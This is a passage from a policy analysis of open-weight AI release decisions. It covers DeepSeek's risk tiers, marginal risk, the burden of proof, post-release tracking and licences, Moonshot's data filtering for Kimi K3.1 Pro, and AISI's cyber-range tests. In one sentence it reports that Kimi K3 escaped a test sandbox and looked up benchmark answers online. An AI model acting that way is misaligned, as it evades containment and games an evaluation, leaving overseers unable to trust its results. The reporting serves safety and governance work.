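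The weakest part is the decision at the top tier. DeepSeek records the safety margin internally. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analysis. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product and operations as well as the safety and legal teams. Inviting outside experts is optional. DeepSeek promises to publish a statement with each model that summarises the test results, including outside ones, and gives its reasons for releasing. Outsiders could then see the argument for release, but probably not the evidence for the safety margin.

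The policy's status is also uncertain. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), the document was gone from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, a day after the company posted it. Readers' saved copies were still circulating.

### When a similar model is already public

DeepSeek's lowest tier depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Withholding a model achieves very little if its release would add very little risk. OpenAI used this argument as part of its case for gpt-oss. A safety framework published by METR (2025) uses similar reasoning for the security of unreleased weights and requires strong protection only for models at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market.

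The argument is sound but often incomplete, because people apply it to the harm and forget the benefit. Suppose an existing open model already provides 90% of what a new one offers to criminals and honest users alike. The new model then adds 10 units of possible harm instead of 100, but only 2 units of benefit instead of 20. Every figure in the worked example shrinks by the same proportion, so waiting is still the better choice. Marginal risk favours early release only if the new model adds relatively more for honest users than for criminals. A model trained for an underserved language might do that, while one that is slightly better at general programming might not.

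Ability is also an incomplete measure of the risk a model adds. A small model that runs on one chip could be weaker than the strongest open model and still spread a dangerous skill to many more people, because the strongest one needs a room full of hardware. DeepSeek's rules would place the small model in L1.

The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases in risk accumulate. If each new model raised the chance of a serious attack by a tenth over the one before, ten releases would make an attack about 2.6 times as likely, even though no single developer had added much. Comparing each model with the latest open one hides this growth. Once a developer publishes an L2 model, it becomes the new baseline, and a later model that is almost as capable can count as L1.

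According to 程, DeepSeek's policy requires staff to record a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, but 程's account mentions no limit on the total. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend periodically reviewing whether accumulated gains in ability should change the threshold for release. A firmer rule would require developers to compare each new model with the best open model of a fixed date, such as a year earlier, and to stay within an absolute limit whatever competitors have published.

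A series of releases also gives developers a reason to test models that are probably harmless. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* makes this case about DeepSeek's V3.2, which it describes as unlikely to be dangerous. At some point a model in such a series will cross a dangerous threshold, and a developer that has stopped testing will find out only after publishing it.

### What delay costs, and rivals who release anyway

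Waiting also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an attack. Until the developer releases the weights, security teams can't run the model on their own systems to look for flaws, and outside researchers can't check the developer's claims about the weights. Small companies and speakers of languages that large developers neglect must use older models or pay for a hosted one, if it serves them at all.

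Nobody has a good estimate of the losses from delaying a release. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies measure the effect of advanced open-weight models. The estimate covers decades of shared software, so it can't show the loss from delaying one model by a month. That loss is probably small if similar models are already available, and larger if the new model is the first that people can run privately for some important task.

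A developer that holds back may also lose users to a competitor that doesn't. Open-weight models are widely used around the world, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes this for Chinese models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted a Chinese turn away from open weights since January 2025, yet the releases have continued. A developer might reasonably conclude that holding back would enrich its competitors without making the world safer.

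This argument is stronger the more likely the rival's release is. Suppose a rival may publish an equivalent model in a month, just as dangerous if this one is dangerous. If the rival is certain to publish, publishing now only brings the benefit and harm forward by a month. With a first-month benefit of 1 and a 5% chance of 5 units of harm, publishing now is slightly better, by 0.75. If the rival certainly won't publish, waiting is better by 1.3. The two choices are equal when the rival's release is about 64% likely. To use this argument, the developer would need to name the rival and give a reason to think its model will be comparable, because a vague expectation that somebody will publish something similar isn't enough.

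Rivals also respond to one another. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to give safety work more time. After OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more testing, rivals still published similar models without presenting comparable tests, so one developer's restraint does not guarantee that the rest will follow. But if each developer cites the others as its reason to hurry, all of them can release sooner than any would have chosen alone.

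### Who has to prove what

Short tests often end without a clear answer, and the decision then depends on who has to prove their case.

| Position | Who must prove what | Evidence that would be enough | After an unclear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable | Worst-case fine-tuning tests below a threshold set in advance, in every serious field, with outside checks | Hold the weights back |
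| Openness first | Critics must show that the release adds serious danger | A modified copy that clearly outperforms modified copies of existing open models on a harmful task, at similar cost | Publish |
| Expected value | Each side must support its estimates | Reasons for each input, and a conclusion that survives plausible changes to them | Wait if a further test is worth its cost |
| DeepSeek's tiers | The developer must prove more as the model's ability rises | Ordinary assessment at L1; tests without filters and committee approval at L2; a safety margin at L3 | Depends on the tier |

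Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. An excerpt from another framework published by METR allows deployment only when the risk is acceptable and requires independent verification for high-stakes judgments. A developer can meet this standard only if someone defines "acceptable" beforehand, because no number of tests can prove that a model is harmless.

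A more basic problem with putting openness first is that critics would have to produce the evidence before the decision, when only the developer's staff could collect it. Critics can't retrain a model or look inside it until they have the weights, which usually means after publication. Putting openness first is more reasonable for a model clearly weaker than those already public, because critics can study the older models and show what people do with them.

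The expected-value approach is the most flexible, but a developer can get almost any answer from it by choosing convenient inputs. Lowering the estimated chance of danger from 5% to 2% is enough to change the answer from waiting to releasing, and nobody could prove the lower estimate wrong. Publishing the estimates before testing would at least make them harder to adjust afterwards.

The developer should have to make the case for releasing any model that may be more capable than existing open models in a dangerous field, since the developer has the weights and the money and chooses the release date. In return, testers should name the test they are waiting for, the result that would allow publication and the day they will report. Otherwise a temporary delay could become a permanent ban without anyone having to justify it.

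## What can still be done once the weights are public

If a later test shows that a published model is dangerous, taking down the original files may do little to stop its spread. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with open weights, people discovered that it could produce images of child sexual abuse. The original download eventually came down, but Transformer reports that the model still circulates widely.

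Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small enough to run on an ordinary home computer, so anyone who kept the file can use it without its developer or a hosting company. Most people can use a much larger model, such as Kimi K3, only through a company with suitable machines. If those companies stopped offering it, casual users would lose access, but a well-funded group that had kept the files could still run it.

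The other measures available after publication are also partial. Some show how dangerous the model is, and others slow its spread or prepare the people it might harm.

### Testing and tracking the copies

Once the weights are public, evaluators can retrain the model or repeat doubtful tests with its filters off, without the developer's permission. With more people testing, someone is also more likely to notice something nobody had planned to look for. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. This became known in August, after Moonshot had published the weights.

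But someone still has to do the testing, and AISI appears never to have published results from its planned test of K3's released weights. Three weeks after GLM-5.2's release, CAISI concluded in its full assessment that the model had probably been the open-weight model most capable at hacking when it came out.

Download counts can help evaluators decide which model to retest first. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Yet it beat gpt-oss on seven of CAISI's eight ability benchmarks, so an evaluator who went by downloads alone would have retested the weaker model first.

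Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same files every day. The counts miss copies that people share privately. A low count doesn't rule out serious harm either, because one of the few downloads could have gone to someone who wants to attack a hospital.

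Modified copies are harder to track than the original. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes methods for inferring which model a modified copy descends from, and a proposal to chart public repositories in a searchable atlas. Evaluators could use the atlas to find and test a model's most popular variants. They would still miss private variants, and a criminal group with a good hacking model would probably keep it private.

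A developer can make tracing easier by marking the model before publication. A fingerprint is a hidden pattern in the model that identifies a copy's origin even after some modification. A watermark is a pattern in the model's text or images that lets investigators link them to the model. Neither identifies the person who ran the model. Someone with the weights can remove either one with some effort, so they are mainly useful against people who don't try to remove them.

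### Restricting copies and reporting misuse

Hosting platforms can remove a model or check who people are before letting them download it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Hugging Face's staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. The platform at first redacted its record of the request, then disclosed part of it after the press took an interest.

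Platforms can act quickly when they have a reason to, but outsiders need to see the reason, because someone could use a safety complaint to get rid of a competitor's model or a politically awkward one. A platform that removes a model should publish who asked for the removal and what evidence they gave, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

Removing a dangerous variant is likely to work better than removing the original, because a variant that appeared yesterday may have a few dozen copies, while the original may have millions. But the platform has to find the variant first, and whoever made it can upload it again under another name. Concordia AI and Z.AI also warn that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

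Licences may give platforms and developers less power to restrict a model's use than they expect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the licences of 500 leading models. Of these, 307 (61.4%) use permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% have custom licences with rules on use, and Google's Gemma models (3.4%) come with a separate policy. Apache 2.0 grants rights too broad for a developer to forbid particular uses. The grant is also irrevocable, so a developer that discovers a danger later cannot add restrictions to copies people already have.

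Custom licences may be hard to enforce. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, and a developer may be unable to sue someone who got the model from another licensee. Businesses will probably obey the terms anyway to avoid legal trouble, but the terms will not deter a ransomware gang. A licence is still of some use for a very large model, because those able to host it are mostly businesses with lawyers.

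Incident reports can show the developer some of the misuse it cannot observe directly. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest watching for abuse of comparable hosted models, since people who misuse one kind of model may well try the same thing with the other. Security companies and hosting providers can add what they find in real attacks. A useful report would name the model and version, describe what the model contributed, and say whether someone had removed its safeguards. Without those details, no one can tell from a rise in "AI-assisted" attacks which release made them easier.

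A lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that a model is safe, because victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Transformer wrote in December 2025 that there were still few concrete examples of people using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, though there were some reports of cyberattacks. This is mildly reassuring about those models but provides almost no evidence about stronger ones.

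### What Moonshot changed in its next model

A developer has far more control over its next model than over one it has already published. Moonshot used some of that control with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched as a hosted service on 23 October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face offered them by that date.

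*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts per task to achieve arbitrary code execution, the final stage, which K3 never reached in the July assessment. The percentages below come from Maier and Constantin.

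| Model | Tasks solved | The same score out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the four percentages, which all match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple. If it had 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the removal worked. Even if the test had twice as many tasks, chance could still explain the difference.

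Moonshot said it removed the data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On these figures, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model by one task, and the released version fell one task short of it. Whether Moonshot met that aim therefore depends on a couple of tasks in a test that only Moonshot has run.

The removal also had a small effect compared with the overall improvement. The score rose by 48 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and would have risen by 57 without the removal. Maier points out that 81% is high for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

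It is not surprising that most of the ability survived. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked best when developers removed material on an entire scientific field. They list hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders draw on much of the same knowledge. A model that learns to find and fix bugs also learns much of what it needs to exploit them. Someone who trained the published weights on security tasks might also restore what Moonshot removed, and the unfiltered version shows that the model can learn it.

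Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Few developers report how a model would have scored without a safety measure, and the figures let outsiders see how modest the effect was.

### What AISI's follow-up adds

On 8 December AISI reported that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

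| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus and other basic protections; the attacker starts inside | 3 complete attacks in 10; average step 20 of 23 | 2 in 10; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced: patched machines and restricted accounts; the attacker starts outside, with only a vulnerable website to target | 1 in 10 | None; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
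| Zero Energy: stronger security and no planted route in | None in 12 | None in 12 |

AISI gave Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro the same tools. It switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro through an API (a connection to a hosted copy) with whatever safeguards the released model had. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks.

With so few attempts, the small differences between the two models are not meaningful. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Zero successes in twelve are consistent with a rate as high as 22%. The main finding is that K3.1 Pro can sometimes break through a network with basic protections. A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on the first network and $420 on the second.

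This is more useful than Moonshot's own test for judging the overall risk, because it shows that removing the data did not leave K3.1 Pro weak at hacking. The model got through networks that were harder than the undefended one K3 had completed in one of ten attempts in July.

AISI's test does not show whether removing the data made a difference, because AISI had no unfiltered version to compare. It also measured a different skill from Moonshot's test, which required the model to build an attack on one piece of software. AISI required the model to move through a whole network in many steps and did not test exploit development. Removing the data could therefore have made K3.1 Pro worse at developing exploits without reducing its ability to move through a network.

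Running the model through a hosted service adds a further uncertainty, because a test of the service cannot confirm that Moonshot serves the same model it published, though it presumably does. Since K3.1 Pro refused nothing, the published weights would probably do about as well. A copy retrained for hacking might do better, but AISI's result does not show how much better.

To check Moonshot's claim directly, an independent evaluator would need both versions and a set of flaws that neither had seen in training. If the true success rates were 90.5% and 81%, the evaluator would need about 210 flaws per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. Testing both versions on the same flaws would reduce that number somewhat. Moonshot would have to lend the unfiltered version under tight security, since a leak would make the more dangerous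 model public.

### How much warning defenders get

AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In July AISI put the gap at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on network attacks. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded in December that the gap had stayed about the same.

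Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly longer estimate, based on an index that ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. The two groups use different tests, and a model can do better on one than the other. By either estimate, defenders have months to prepare once a closed model shows a new ability.

Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind closed models. Closed models improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026, and open-weight models have begun to reach that higher level after the usual delay. More gains will follow, because closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run.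 GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, had never done so.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the network, came out in November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could solve it between March and June 2027, or sooner, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra had also solved it. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of current closed models during 2027. These are projections from a short history, and one unusually good open-weight release could shorten the gap.

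The results from the three simulated networks suggest how to use the time. Antivirus and other basic protections did not reliably stop K3.1 Pro, but it never got into the network that had no known weaknesses. A company can get closer to that standard by installing updates, limiting what each account can do and taking down neglected public websites. It can also have someone watch the alarms. Nobody did so in the simulations, and an attack that worked there might fail against a team that responds within minutes.

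Companies with access to the strongest closed models can use these models to search their own software for flaws before attackers get a comparable model, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre encourages them to use AI in their defences. Open-weight models help too, because a company can run them without sending private code to anyone. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

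Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Both can be right about different organisations. A software company with its own security team can do a lot in five months, but a hospital with old equipment may need most of that time to get a budget approved, so it depends on its suppliers to send out fixes early.

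The estimates cover only hacking. Defences against a biological attack, such as stocks of vaccine, could take much longer than seven months to build.

### A follow-up plan agreed before release

Drug companies confirmed their early results sooner when they began the confirmatory study before approval. Similarly, an open-weight developer should plan its follow-up before releasing the weights. The plan below is an example for a large model with a provisional finding on hacking like K3's. Its deadlines count from the day the weights are released.

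| Deadline | Test by an independent evaluator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Repeat the pre-release tests on the published weights | Score clearly above the hosted model's | Correct the provisional finding and tell hosting companies |
| 45 days | Remove the refusals, retrain the model for hacking, and repeat the hacking and biology tests | At least 6 complete network attacks in 20, or a biology score above a published threshold | Warn security or health agencies privately, then publish; the developer holds back its next model's weights until that model passes the same test |
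| 90 days | Test the ten most downloaded modified copies | A copy crosses a 45-day threshold that the original did not | Ask platforms to remove the copy and hosts to stop running it |
| 180 days | Compare the model with the newest open and closed models | The original comparison no longer holds | Replace the provisional finding |

The trigger of six successes in 20 attempts is meant for a model that succeeded about 10% of the time before release. If retraining made no difference, the model would reach six successes by luck only about 1% of the time. If retraining raised its success rate to 50%, it would reach six about 98% of the time. A test with ten attempts and a trigger of five would miss that increase 38% of the time. Ten extra attempts are cheap at the prices AISI reported, so there is little reason to run the smaller test.

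The last deadline roughly matches the time lag between closed and open models, and the label on the original finding can expire then.

At the staff and computing prices assumed earlier for the pre-release tests, the plan would cost about $300,000: $33,000 for the first repeat, $214,000 for the retraining work, $20,000 to examine the modified copies and $33,000 for the final comparison. A model as large as K3.1 Pro needs more machines and would cost more.

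The developer should pay the whole amount to a third party before it publishes the weights. The third party would pay the evaluator for each report delivered on time, whatever its findings. The developer could correct factual errors within a fixed period, perhaps a week, but could not stop publication. A contract could also require the evaluator to meet AEF-1, a standard covering independence, access and transparency from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and RAND.

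Publishing every result on a fixed date can conflict with warning defenders first. If the evaluator finds that a retrained copy of the model can break into well-defended networks, an immediate report would also alert attackers to this. The plan could allow up to 30 days between the private warning and the public report, and let the evaluator leave out the working method permanently. It should not allow the evaluator to withhold the result entirely, because a missed date would be the only public sign that something was wrong.

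A plan like this needs less cooperation than a drug trial because, once the weights are public and the money is set aside, the evaluator can finish most of the work even if the developer loses interest. The developer can still withhold what it never published, such as an unfiltered version of the model or records of misuse on its hosted service. The contract should therefore list those items and require the developer to hand them over before release.

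### Who could enforce the plan

The European Union still has some legal power once the weights are public. Developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate the model and test it against attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, these duties also apply to openly licensed models. The AI Act binds any developer that places such a model on the European market, including the Chinese developers that have not signed the Code of Practice.

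These duties would support parts of the plan, especially incident reporting. They do not set its particular tests, deadlines or triggers, so a developer would have to commit to those separately. Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such a request could end the official download but would not remove the copies on other people's machines.

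Under European rules, someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk also becomes a provider with legal duties. Regulators could enforce these duties against a company that retrains a model and sells the result, but an anonymous uploader is much harder to reach. Concordia AI and Z.AI say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

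American enforcement is weaker. In August, The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework did not yet cover open-weight models. CAISI can test such a model after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but the developer has no obligation to act on the findings.

Hosting platforms could do more than either government in the short term. Hugging Face or a large cloud company could refuse to host any model above a certain level of ability unless its developer had paid for a follow-up plan. Such a rule would apply to developers in every country and take effect before release, when it can still influence what the developer does. A developer could move to a more permissive platform, but it would lose some of the users and customers it hoped to gain.

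The promise to hold back the next model is the hardest to enforce because only the developer or a regulator can stop a new release, whereas the evaluator's money is already set aside and platforms can act on their own. A developer could make the promise more costly to break by writing it into contracts with its largest customers, or by giving the third party a further sum to hold, which the developer would forfeit if it published the model early.
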